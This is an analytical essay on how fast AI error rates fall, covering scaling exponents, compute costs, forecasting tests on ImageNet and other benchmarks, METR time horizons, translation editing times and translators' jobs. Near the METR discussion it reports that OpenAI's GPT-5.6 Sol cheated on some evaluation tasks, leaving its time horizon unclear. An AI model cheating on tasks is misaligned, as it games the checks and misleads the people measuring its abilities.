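Experiments support the power law in the derivation, at least for training data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained systems at the Chinese company Baidu on portions of a training set, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each portion. In every field they tried, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents with the formula $2^{1/a}$.

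| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Extra data to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Top-5 | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Top-1 | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times |

The first two rows describe the same systems. If the training data doubled every year, their top-5 errors would halve every two years and their top-1 errors every 3.2 years, so even progress this regular has no single yearly rate.

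Two speech systems with quite different designs had the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues found that, in general, a better design lowered the whole error curve by some proportion but didn't make it steeper, so a new method gives a one-off cut in errors. For better methods alone to produce a steady exponential trend, researchers would have to find new ones at regular intervals, each cutting errors by the same proportion.

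The power law also has limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image systems did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected that, with enough data, wrong labels and other limits would stop error from falling, although their experiments on real tasks didn't reach that point.

Later results suggest that ImageNet did get that far, or close to it. Adding Google's collection of 300 million photographs gave one version of the image model MaxViT over 200 times as much training data. With an exponent of 0.309, its top-1 error should have dropped from 13.3% to about 2.5%, but it dropped only to 11.2%. Wrong labels and the model's unchanged size probably each explain some of the gap. The smallest speech system at Baidu stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one about three and a half times its size stopped at 860. Rosenfeld (2021),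 in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, likewise found that error depends on both data and model size.

These results give a rough exponent for computing. The computing needed for training is proportional to the amount of data times the size of the model, if the model goes through the data a fixed number of times. For ImageNet, the best model size grew as the amount of data to the power of 0.573, so computing grew as data to the power of 1.573. The exponent relating top-1 error to computing is then 0.309/1.573, or about 0.2, so halving the error takes about 34 times as much computing.

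### The computing bill for lower error

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) gives a much more pessimistic estimate. It uses results from 1,058 papers to examine how error rates and computing power moved together across the whole field. A 2022 revision covers 1,527 papers, but few of them reported how much computing power they used. The revision's main ImageNet estimate is based on 80 systems.

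| Task (2022 revision) | Computing grows as 1/error to the power of | Extra computing to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions about a text | 10.5 | 1,400 times |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 10.8 | 1,800 times |
| Finding objects in photographs | 16 | 66,000 times |
| Finding names in text | 37 | 160 billion times |

These figures estimate computing from the capacity of the hardware and the time it ran. Counting the operations directly is more precise and gives a power of about 12.5 for ImageNet, so each halving of the error rate takes more than 5,000 times the computing.

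Of the four fields, only image recognition has a usable estimate. The researchers didn't study summarisation, and they found only seven speech systems with enough information about the computing used. For translation, the 2020 version gave a power of around 50, but according to the revision, the systems differed too little in computing to support any estimate. The 2020 version also seems to have subtracted BLEU scores from 100 to get an "error" of 54.4% for English to French, and then estimated the cost of reducing it to 10%, which would require an unrealistic BLEU score of 90.

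Thompson and colleagues also projected the cost of future ImageNet records:

| | 2020 version | 2022 revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Extra computing to reach 5% | 100,000 times | 567 times |
| Cost of training a system with 5% error | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The estimated extra computing needed to reach a 5% error rate fell by a factor of almost 200 in two years. Most of the fall came from the better starting point, because starting from 9.0% would have required about 4,000 times as much computing even with the 2020 exponent. The rest came from a lower estimate of the exponent. A different curve, which fitted the 2022 data about as well, gave a cost of $100 trillion for reaching 5%.

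### Why the estimates disagree

Halving the error on ImageNet takes about 34 times as much computing according to the Baidu experiments and more than 5,000 times according to the survey of papers. In July 2020, commenting on the Alignment Forum post *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that the survey's researchers had collected scattered results from the literature and ignored precise experiments that scale a single design up or down.

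The 2022 revision responds that such experiments can mislead. Researchers often take a strong system and shrink it, and a design that performs badly when small will appear to improve very quickly with size. The revision gives the example of NASNet. Extrapolating its curve to the computing budget of one of the largest image models gives an error of 6.85%, when the actual record was 9.0%.

This is a good reason to distrust extrapolations from a single design, but the survey's own exponent has problems too. Papers report computing poorly, and errors in those figures flatten the fitted line, which makes computing look less useful than it is. Computing explains 71% of the variation in the survey's ImageNet data. If bad computing figures caused all the remaining scatter, the true exponent would be about 8.7, and halving the error would take about 400 times as much computing.

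Wrong labels flatten the line as well. AlexNet's top-1 error of 36.7% had halved twice by the time the record reached 9.0%. If six points of each figure came from labels that no system could match, the real error would have gone from 30.7% to 3.0%, which is 3.4 halvings for the same growth in computing. (Six points is about the lowest estimate of label errors, though the real limit is somewhat less strict.)

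*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives a third estimate, using a formula fitted to 124 image systems that separates the effects of computing, data and better methods. The exponent for computing is 0.154, so halving the part of the error that comes from limited computing would take about 90 times as much computing power. The interval around the exponent runs from 0.075 to 0.229, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 20 to 10,000. Nobody seems to know the exponent well enough to forecast a date or a cost.

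### What happened after the projections

As Thompson and colleagues expected, nobody has reached a 5% top-1 error on ImageNet. The record has hardly moved since 2022, but the cost of computing is probably not the main reason. Around a tenth of the labels are wrong, which a power law doesn't take into account, so even 567 times as much computing might not have brought the error down to 5%. Developers have also spent their money on general models, which they don't tune for this test.

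The wider prediction, that the demand for computing would "soon be constraining" for a range of applications, has held up poorly for AI in general. Progress sped up on most of Epoch AI's measures after 2023. Developers were willing to pay for much more computing and also found ways to get more out of it.

### Cheaper training at the same accuracy

Improvements of this second kind are harder to see in a list of records. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured them by training open-source versions of designs from 2012 to 2019 and counting the operations each needed to reach a fixed target. Their main target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. The most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it reached the target with 44 times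 less computing.

| Target | Time between systems | Saving in computing | Time for the computing to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | about 7 years | 44 times | 16 months |
| ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet | 4 years | 10 times | 17 months |
| English to French, level of an early neural system | 3 years | 61 times | 6 months |
| English to French, level of Google's 2016 system | 1 year | 9 times | 4 months |

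OpenAI, where both researchers worked, announced the 16-month figure in a blog post and pointed out that Moore's law would have given only an 11-fold saving over the same period. The exact figure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It trained for 90 rounds but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If its creators had stopped there, the saving would be 30-fold and the halving time about 18 months.

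The 16 months is the halving time for the computing power needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, not for errors. Every system in the comparison has about the same error rate, because Hernandez and Brown set AlexNet's accuracy as the target. That requirement for computing power could fall every year while the accuracy record did not improve. A system trained with a very large amount of computing power could also break the record without appearing in the efficiency series.

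Converting the saving in computing into a fall in errors requires the exponent $a$. If a saving of this size applied at every level of accuracy, it would have the same effect as doubling computing power every 16 months. With actual computing power held constant, errors would then halve every 6.7 years for $a = 0.2$, or every 17 years for $a = 0.08$, roughly the survey's figure. Treating 16 months as the time errors take to halve would overstate the pace of improvement by a factor of between five and twelve.

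The assumption that the computing needed falls at the same rate for every accuracy level is also doubtful. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the computing needed to reach 60% top-1 accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the computing needed to reach 88% halves in less than one month. Old designs would need extremely large amounts of computing to reach 88%, so any new design that gets there appears to save an enormous amount.

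The overall estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, with an interval of four to 25 months. The survey's revised data imply about 11 months, since three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing. By that estimate, ImageNet errors would still fall by 5% a year if the field stopped increasing its computing.

Whether methods improve at a constant pace is unknown. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that they do because they had too little data to test it. They found that the sources of progress changed. Better methods account for 65% of the predicted gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and computing power accounts for the rest. From the earlier ResNeXt-101 to the much later ViT-e, better methods account for 30%, computing power for 42% and extra data for 28%. A smooth curve through all of these systems would combine different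 causes at different times, much like the product of S-curves that Ge and colleagues describe.

### "Logarithmic rather than exponential"

People often multiply these trends together. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that by 2030 better methods will multiply effective computing by 100 to 1,000, bigger budgets by 1,000 to 10,000 and better hardware by 8 to 13. Together they would give the largest systems 800,000 to 130 million times the effective computing of 2020. The post assumes that spending will grow more slowly than it had in recent years, because at the recent pace a single training run would have cost at least $100 billion by 2025.

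One commenter objected that gains on ImageNet itself were "logarithmic rather than exponential" and seemed to have reached a cap. The commenter also thought efficiency gains on a solved task were a poor guide to progress, because doing something more efficiently is much easier once somebody has shown how to do it. Another commenter replied that the best models were already more accurate than the labels, citing the relabelling study by Beyer and colleagues. The post's author later added that they felt less confident about algorithmic progress.

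The first commenter was right about the slowdown, which is even larger on Beyer and colleagues' better labels, so the reply doesn't successfully defend the trend. But slow gains in accuracy don't contradict the post's exponentials, which are about computing. If $a$ is 0.08, an 800,000-fold increase in effective computing would cut the error to a third of its starting value, and if $a$ is 0.2, to a fifteenth. Neither calculation allows for wrong labels.

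### Researchers as an input

Other inputs besides computing power have also grown quickly. Hernandez and Brown cite a study by economists which found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think this was probably important for keeping up the pace. If each record adds less than the one before, as Erdil and Sevilla found, records must come faster to keep the trend steady, which probably takes more people as well as more machines.

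Douglas and Verstyuk try to measure both contributions. Besides their own index, they follow the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents, the ratings of chess programs, accuracy on ImageNet and scores on a word-prediction test called Penn Treebank. Papers and patents double about every ten years, while the index and the chess ratings double every 2.5 to 3 years. They explain this output, $Y$, with a standard formula from economics:

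$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8}$$

Here $K$ is the stock of computing power, $L$ the number of computer scientists and $A$ a measure of productivity. The exponents come from data on American research and development firms, not from AI data. These firms pay about 80% of the value they add to their staff, and in competitive markets that share equals the exponent for labour. Doubling the number of researchers therefore raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by 15%.

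The formula seems to explain the growth in papers if we ignore growth in the number of researchers. Computing doubles every two years, so with an exponent of 0.2, output doubles every ten. If the number of researchers also grew by just 3% a year, output would double every 7.4 years. Douglas and Verstyuk indeed note that papers and patents have usually fallen short of the formula's predictions in the last decade.

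The benchmark index, by contrast, grows too fast. Computing alone could make it double every 2.5 years only if computing doubled every six months. The researchers suggest that the computing used for AI may have grown that fast, since AI's share of all computing has risen. Sales by the chip maker Nvidia rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Such growth would explain the benchmark gains, but they concede that it wouldn't fit the number of papers. It is hard to explain both outputs with the same inputs when they grow at such different rates.

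The ImageNet series is weaker evidence still. Douglas and Verstyuk take the logarithm of top-5 accuracy rather than of the error rate. The winning accuracy rose from 71.8% in 2010 to 97.75% in 2017, which is less than half a doubling, and it can't double again because accuracy can't exceed 100%. They then standardise all the series to a common scale before plotting them. If that step gives the series the same spread as well as the same average, it would make the lines rise at similar rates whatever the original growth was. Their $R^2$ of 0.66 on 12 observations for ImageNet is also unimpressive for two quantities that both rise over time.

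Computing, researchers and spending have all grown together, so the past record can't show clearly how much each contributed. A long slowdown in one of them would make this clearer. Douglas and Verstyuk leave open how AI affects the productivity of its own researchers. In their formula, labour has four times the weight of computing, so AI systems that can do a researcher's work could change the rate of progress much more than faster growth in computing would.

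## Projecting accuracy trends into the future

If error rates fall by the same proportion every year, a forecaster can predict next year's lowest error rate by multiplying this year's by a constant. The forecaster must first choose a scale, a curve, a starting year and a maximum accuracy. ImageNet is a good test of these choices because the outcome is known.

### A test on ImageNet

Suppose that at the end of 2015 a forecaster takes the winning top-5 errors from the competition, 28.2% in 2010 and 3.57% in 2015. She plots errors on a logarithmic scale, draws a straight line through the two points, and assumes that errors can fall all the way to zero. The slope is

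$$k = \frac{\ln(28.2/3.57)}{5} = 0.413$$

which means that errors fall by 34% a year. The line gives 1.6% for 2017 and 0.2% for 2022.

The 2017 winner's error was 2.25%, about 44% higher than the trend line projects. The best comparable figure for 2022 is about 1%, five times the projection, from a November 2021 system. That system also trained on a large collection of extra photographs, which the competition's winners did not have, so the real gap between the projection and actual progress is larger.

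Other choices of scale, curve and floor lead to very different numbers from the same two scores:

| Projection from the 2010 and 2015 errors | 2017 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line in percentage points | below zero | below zero |
| Steady rise in log-odds | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Exponential | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Exponential down to a floor of 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Power law, with 2010 as year 1 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
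| Actual | 2.25% | about 1% |

The floor of 2.4% is the combined error of two human annotators. It would have seemed a reasonable limit in 2015, but the winning system went below it two years later. The power law comes closest because it slows down over time, as progress did. With 2009 as year 1, it would have been almost exactly right (2.4% and 1.1%), but nobody in 2015 had a good reason to prefer that curve or that starting year.

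The choice of starting year matters as much as the choice of curve. An exponential through the 2012 and 2015 errors gives 1.3% for 2017, a less accurate forecast than the line from 2010 gives. A forecast made at the end of 2011, from only two scores, would have been 15% for 2017, nearly seven times the real error. The same method was far too pessimistic just before AlexNet and too optimistic just after ResNet.

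A careful forecaster would also give a range. On Farmer and Lafond's definition, in which each year's change is a constant plus a random shock, the standard error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead on the logarithmic scale is

$$s\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of past yearly changes and $s$ their standard deviation. The $\tau$ under the root comes from future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ from not knowing the average rate exactly. The five changes up to 2015 have a standard deviation of 0.21. That gives a 95% range of 0.6% to 4.2% for 2017 and 0.02% to 2.2% for 2022.

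Both actual results fall inside those ranges, so the data don't refute the exponential as a forecast, but the ranges are too wide to be very informative. The 2022 range runs from 18 to 2,200 mistakes on 100,000 photographs.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of four benchmarks

Forecasts written in advance are better evidence than curves fitted afterwards, because it is easy to pick a curve that fits once the outcome is known. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned such forecasts in August 2021. Through the forecasting platform Hypermind, 60 to 70 people predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probability distributions as well as single numbers.

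Two of the benchmarks test language models, MATH with competition mathematics problems and MMLU with multiple-choice exam questions. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video. The fourth benchmark measures robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. A program alters each picture slightly to fool the system, and the score is the share of pictures that the system still classifies correctly.

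| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Errors compared with the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 43% fewer |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 24% fewer |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 9% fewer |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 13% more |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, while the two vision results were within them but towards the edges. Steinhardt was worried because abilities had improved faster than forecast and robustness more slowly.

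The MATH result shows how much such a verdict can depend on timing. The record was 6.9% when the forecasters made their predictions and still about 7% until the day the question closed, when Google researchers published their model Minerva's score of 50.3%. Had they published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high rather than too low. No smooth curve through the earlier scores would have predicted either 7% or 50.3%.

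Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters were not trying hard. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026 without those limits. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

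Forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares several groups, on MATH and MMLU only. The MATH record for June 2023 was 69.6%, compared with the 21% forecast in 2021. That result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, published in July 2022, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about equally well. The Hypermind forecasters finalised their predictions a month later than he did but still missed badly on MMLU.

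In a separate tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with strong records on other kinds of questions) first predicted the top 2024 MATH score at around the time Minerva came out. They gave only a 5% chance that it would be above 55%, but the record passed 55% a year early. They raised their forecasts in a later round. AI experts in the same tournament did somewhat better.

These comparisons rest on two benchmarks, so they can't establish who forecasts best. Steinhardt's reasoning is more instructive than his ranking. For MATH, he listed sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and thought that together they could easily add 14 points. The actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that future models would also train on more data, and extrapolating a curve would have hidden this mistake. The rules for what counts as a result also matter, because GPT-4 had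 reached 84.3% on MATH by August 2023 with a tool for running code, but the forecasting question excluded calculators.

### Translated's editing times

Translated, a company that sells professional translation and a machine translation system called ModernMT, made a much bolder projection. At a conference in 2022, its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, announced that the company had measured how fast AI was approaching "singularity". By this he meant the point at which a top professional needs no more time to correct a machine's translation than to check a colleague's.

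Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines time to edit as the time a translator takes to correct a machine's draft, divided by the number of words in the original. The company has records of two billion such edits by 136,000 freelancers. According to The Next Web (2023), the average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023. A translator takes about one second a word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

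The company's graph of these averages is close to a straight line, and the company expected to reach one second "within the next several years". The Next Web reported that this would happen in around five years, or about 2028, while Futurism put it within seven years.

The date depends on the curve, as it did for ImageNet. From mid-2015 to the end of 2022 the time fell by 0.2 seconds a year, so a straight line reaches one second at the end of 2027. If the time instead falls by the same proportion every year, about 7%, it reaches one second in 2032. If one second is a floor and only the excess above it shrinks by a constant proportion, the excess halves every five or six years and the time never reaches one second. The straight line also implies, implausibly, that by about 2033 translators would need no time at all to check a text.

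Translated's explanation for the straight line resembles the argument about computing power in the previous section. Each further step takes exponentially more resources, but computing power, training data and the efficiency of training methods were all growing exponentially. The line should therefore bend if any of them slows for long. The company also expected a sudden drop whenever a new kind of model arrived, but didn't find one. The company suggests that translators switched to new models at different times, which would have spread out the gains.

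Time to edit has advantages over BLEU because it measures work that customers pay for and gives more weight to a small mistake that takes a long time to understand than to an obvious one. The data selection is more doubtful. The company kept only six languages with plentiful training text and left out every sentence that translators hadn't changed. As machines improve, more of their best sentences drop out of the average, so the measure probably understates progress. It is also unclear why the average should ever reach the time for a translation that needs no correction, since it includes only sentences that needed correcting.

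Translated had a commercial interest in the announcement. By its own count, raw machine translations still contained about 50 errors per thousand words, compared with about 10 after a professional had reviewed them.

In March 2026 the news site OKDiario was still repeating the forecast, under the headline *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026), though the date had been five years away in January 2023. The shift could reflect slower progress or a journalist reusing an old estimate, and the article is weak evidence for either. The WMT translation contest is a better check on the claim behind the date. The best machines there now often match or beat the human translations, though people produce those under time pressure. Trombetti may therefore turn out to be roughly right about quality, even if nobody has confirmed his linear trend.

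### A scale without a ceiling

Forecasters could avoid ceilings with a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most developed attempt at such a scale. It puts many benchmarks on one log-odds scale, using models evaluated on several benchmarks to link the easy ones to the hard ones. When one benchmark saturates, a harder one can extend the scale.

The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that only comparisons between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though that depends on the choice of S-curve. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be rated, and adding new results can slightly change the scores of old models.

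Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason step by step, and another to earlier and non-reasoning models. The index rose 14 points a year on the first line and 6 on the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had earlier made a similar estimate, putting a year's progress at about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which is 12 points on the current scale.

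Epoch AI fitted the newer line to records up to June 2026 and extended it to the start of 2027, which makes it possible to check the projection:

| Date | Best model so far | Index | Trend line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Mid-August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 164.5 |
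| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 168 |

Epoch AI reported the last score in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. It is six points above the trend line, or about five months ahead of it, and just inside the 90% range for that week, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was also above the line. From June to November the index rose about twice as fast as the trend, with no new record over the summer.

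The projection was fairly accurate over a few months, though too low. Over a longer period, the slope may change, and a line fitted beforehand would miss that. If the non-reasoning trend had continued, the index would have been about 146 in November 2026, 28 points below the actual record and a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The index also can't be used to continue the older series for photographs, speech, translation and summaries, because Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that aren't saturated, and a specialised system can score low even if it excels at its own task. The recent acceleration may not extend to those tasks either. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers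 are harder to verify. Translation and summarisation are surely among them.

### METR's exponential and the S-curve

METR's time horizon for software tasks also has no ceiling. METR's original report forecast that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, and GPT-5's time horizon was about three hours in August 2025, so the time horizon would have to double nearly six more times to meet the forecast.

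How soon models could complete month-long tasks depends on the doubling time of the task length they can handle. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with a larger set of tasks, estimates a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, the same as the earlier version. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131. At 196 days per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks in about September 2028, and at 131 days they would do so a year earlier.

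Changing the tasks thus shortened the estimated recent doubling time by a fifth, although the speed of progress had not changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, predicts that the fast rate will be temporary. It attributes the speed to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding successful attempts. That spending can't keep growing as fast once it makes up a large share of the computing budget.

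Ge, Bastani and Bastani go further and question whether the trend is exponential at all. They fitted an S-curve with a turning point in June 2025, and also a model that multiplies two components, the ability of the underlying language model and the extra ability that comes from reasoning. Each component follows its own S-curve, with a turning point in November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning.

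They compared how closely the curves fit the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two components, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 |

The S-curve's apparent advantage is huge, but the comparison favours it. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimised this error, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms. On the plain scale, missing a three-hour model by 20% adds about 200 times as much squared error as missing a five-minute model by half, so the newest few models almost entirely determine the result. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and all the curves were judged on the data they were fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say that the forecasts should be judged on newer data.

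The newer data are messy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026 METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if attempts with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

Even the lowest of these figures is well above the ceiling of the single S-curve, which is six hours at most and probably lower. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, METR's exponential gives about 9 hours for late June 2026 with the slower doubling time and 17 hours with the faster one. The 11-hour estimate lies between them. So the single S-curve is very probably wrong, at least with that turning point. The exponential fits the estimate, but this wasn't a very strict test. A stricter one would need new tasks, because only 5 of the 228 in METR's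 set take a person 16 hours or more.

The two-component model is harder to reject. Its forecasts match METR's until about July 2026 and then flatten. The reasoning component can at most double after its turning point in June 2026, and the other component has already passed its turning point. METR's trend gives one or two doublings between June and December, so the two forecasts for the end of 2026 differ by a factor of three at most. The uncertainty in a single measurement can be much larger. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of METR's interval was 13 times the bottom.

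Epoch AI's index offers an indirect check. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's estimate for recent models. The index rose more than 11 points between June and November 2026, which would amount to over two doublings in five months, when the two-component model predicted that growth would be levelling off. The ratio may no longer hold for such capable models, and Ge and colleagues allowed that a new breakthrough could restart exponential growth. Still, the index shows no sign of the plateau they thought plausible for 2026.

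## What a steady trend would imply

People usually care about a trend in error rates because of what might follow from it. Translated, for example, extended its line of editing times to put a date on "singularity". To get from a falling error rate to a consequence like that, a forecaster needs some or all of these premises:

1. The error rate on a benchmark halves at regular intervals.
2. The error rate in real use falls along with it.
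3. Fewer errors in real use make new uses possible.
4. Progress in these fields is a good guide to progress in AI generally.

The strongest evidence that errors halve regularly comes from the ImageNet competition, where the winning error fell by an average of 30% a year for seven years. The main objection is that such rates don't last. Errors on Switchboard telephone calls stayed at about 15% for seven years, and the ImageNet record has barely improved since 2022. Even if errors did halve every few years, the other premises would still have to hold.

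### Errors on the test and errors in use

Recht and colleagues' second ImageNet test is the best evidence that benchmark results carry over to new material. It ranked systems in nearly the same order as the original, so someone who picks a system by its benchmark score will usually pick a good one.

Error rates carry over much less well. OpenAI's Whisper got 2.7% of words wrong on audiobooks and 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces puzzle games for testing AI, describes one way developers can misjudge how well a system will do on new data. Test items often closely resemble the training data, so a system that has memorised quirks of that data does well on the test and then badly on customers' data.

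Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news report, describes a rare measurement of translation errors in use. John Zimmerman, whose non-profit translates Wikipedia articles from AI drafts, studied 119 articles across ten language pairs, which took 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours an article. The translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publishing it. Three in four corrections fixed mistakes the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the mistakes changed the meaning.

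Zimmerman concluded that nobody should publish such drafts unchecked. An encyclopaedia needs its facts to be right, and a machine can beat a hurried translator in the WMT contest and still get facts wrong.

Better systems can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, saw an AI translation that turned "micro" into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. She says the text around such mistakes now reads so naturally that people miss them. Suppose a draft has ten errors per thousand words and a checker catches 90% of them, so one reaches the reader. If the next system halves the benchmark error, leaving five per thousand words, but the checker catches only 80% of them, one still reaches the reader.

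### What each halving buys

If each word has the same chance $w$ of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an $n$-word transcript needs no correcting with probability $(1-w)^n$.

| Word error rate | Perfect 20-word sentences | Perfect 200-word messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | almost none |
| 5% | 36% | almost none |
| 2.5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.63% | 88% | 29% |
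| 0.31% | 94% | 53% |

If errors halve every three years, the table covers 15 years of steady progress. Someone who dictates single sentences gets most of the benefit in the first six years, while someone who dictates 200-word messages gets almost none in that time and most of it in the last six.

Halving the errors raises the share of perfect texts from about $q^2$ to $q$, and the gain, $q - q^2$, is largest when $q$ is one half. So the most useful halving takes the share of perfect texts from 25% to 50%. It starts when the average text has about 1.4 errors, which is a word error rate of 7% for the sentence and 0.7% for the message.

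Real errors cluster in noisy recordings and around certain speakers, so they aren't independent. Suppose a system makes no errors for half of its users and gets 10% of words wrong for the other half. The average error rate is 5%, but 56% of 20-word sentences come out perfect, compared with 36% if errors were independent and equally likely for all users. Halving the error rate then makes a large difference, but only to the second group.

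The people with the worst transcripts can also be the ones who notice an improvement least. If Whisper's error rate halved everywhere, the formula implies that the share of 20-word sentences transcribed perfectly would rise from 58% to 76% on audiobooks, but only from practically none to 2% in the meetings recorded with a distant microphone.

This is the strongest argument for the premise that fewer errors make new uses possible, and also the main objection to it. A system can become useful for a job quite suddenly while its error rate falls smoothly, but the error rate at which that happens depends on the job. Zimmerman thinks raw AI translation is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists, where a small mistake does little harm. It is clearly not the right choice for drug doses.

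Growing use can also cancel out gains in accuracy. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month, according to Realtid. If people translate twice as much each time the error rate halves, the total number of errors stays the same.

### Why half the errors isn't twice the ability

When a transcription system's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the ratio of right to wrong words roughly doubles, from 9 to 19. The number of right words rises by only 6%, while the number of perfect 20-word sentences triples. All three figures describe the same improvement, and calling any one of them the system's "capability" would be arbitrary.

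For someone paying for translation, the time it takes matters more than any of these measures. According to the translation company Translated, a translator in early 2023 needed about two seconds a word to correct a machine's draft, and about one second a word to check a translation that needed no changes. If the extra second shrinks in proportion to the errors, halving the errors cuts the time per word from 2 seconds to 1.5, a saving of 25%. The next halving saves 17%, and the one after that 10%.

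If the client then decides that nobody needs to check the text, the remaining second disappears at once. That could be the largest saving, but whether it happens depends on the error rate, the consequences of a mistake and who bears them.

### Translators' jobs and pay

Translators' work was already in trouble before Microsoft claimed human parity in Chinese to English news translation in March 2018, and the trouble has continued long since. If machines replaced people as soon as they passed a human baseline, that work would have held up until about then and collapsed soon afterwards.

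Llanos-Paredes and Frey, of Oxford University, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate came out as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse in places where people used Google Translate more. They checked the result with placebo tests and an instrumental variable, which tries to isolate differences in use unrelated to the local job market. They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German in other occupations.

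VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), a column on the study, describes a decline in translator employment in those places. CNN's *Like digging ‘your own professional grave’* (2026) describes the result as slower job growth. The decline is therefore probably relative to places where people used Google Translate less.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 newsletter, reports US figures that fit this. Growth in the number of interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010, and their pay relative to other workers peaked at about the same time. That was eight years before the parity claim, when machine translations were plainly worse than human ones. Over the past five years the number of translators has fallen markedly. Their share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is below the economy-wide average for the first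 time.

Most of that fall came after the BLEU record on the 2014 English-to-German test had stopped rising, so a chart of benchmark records would not have helped anyone predict it.

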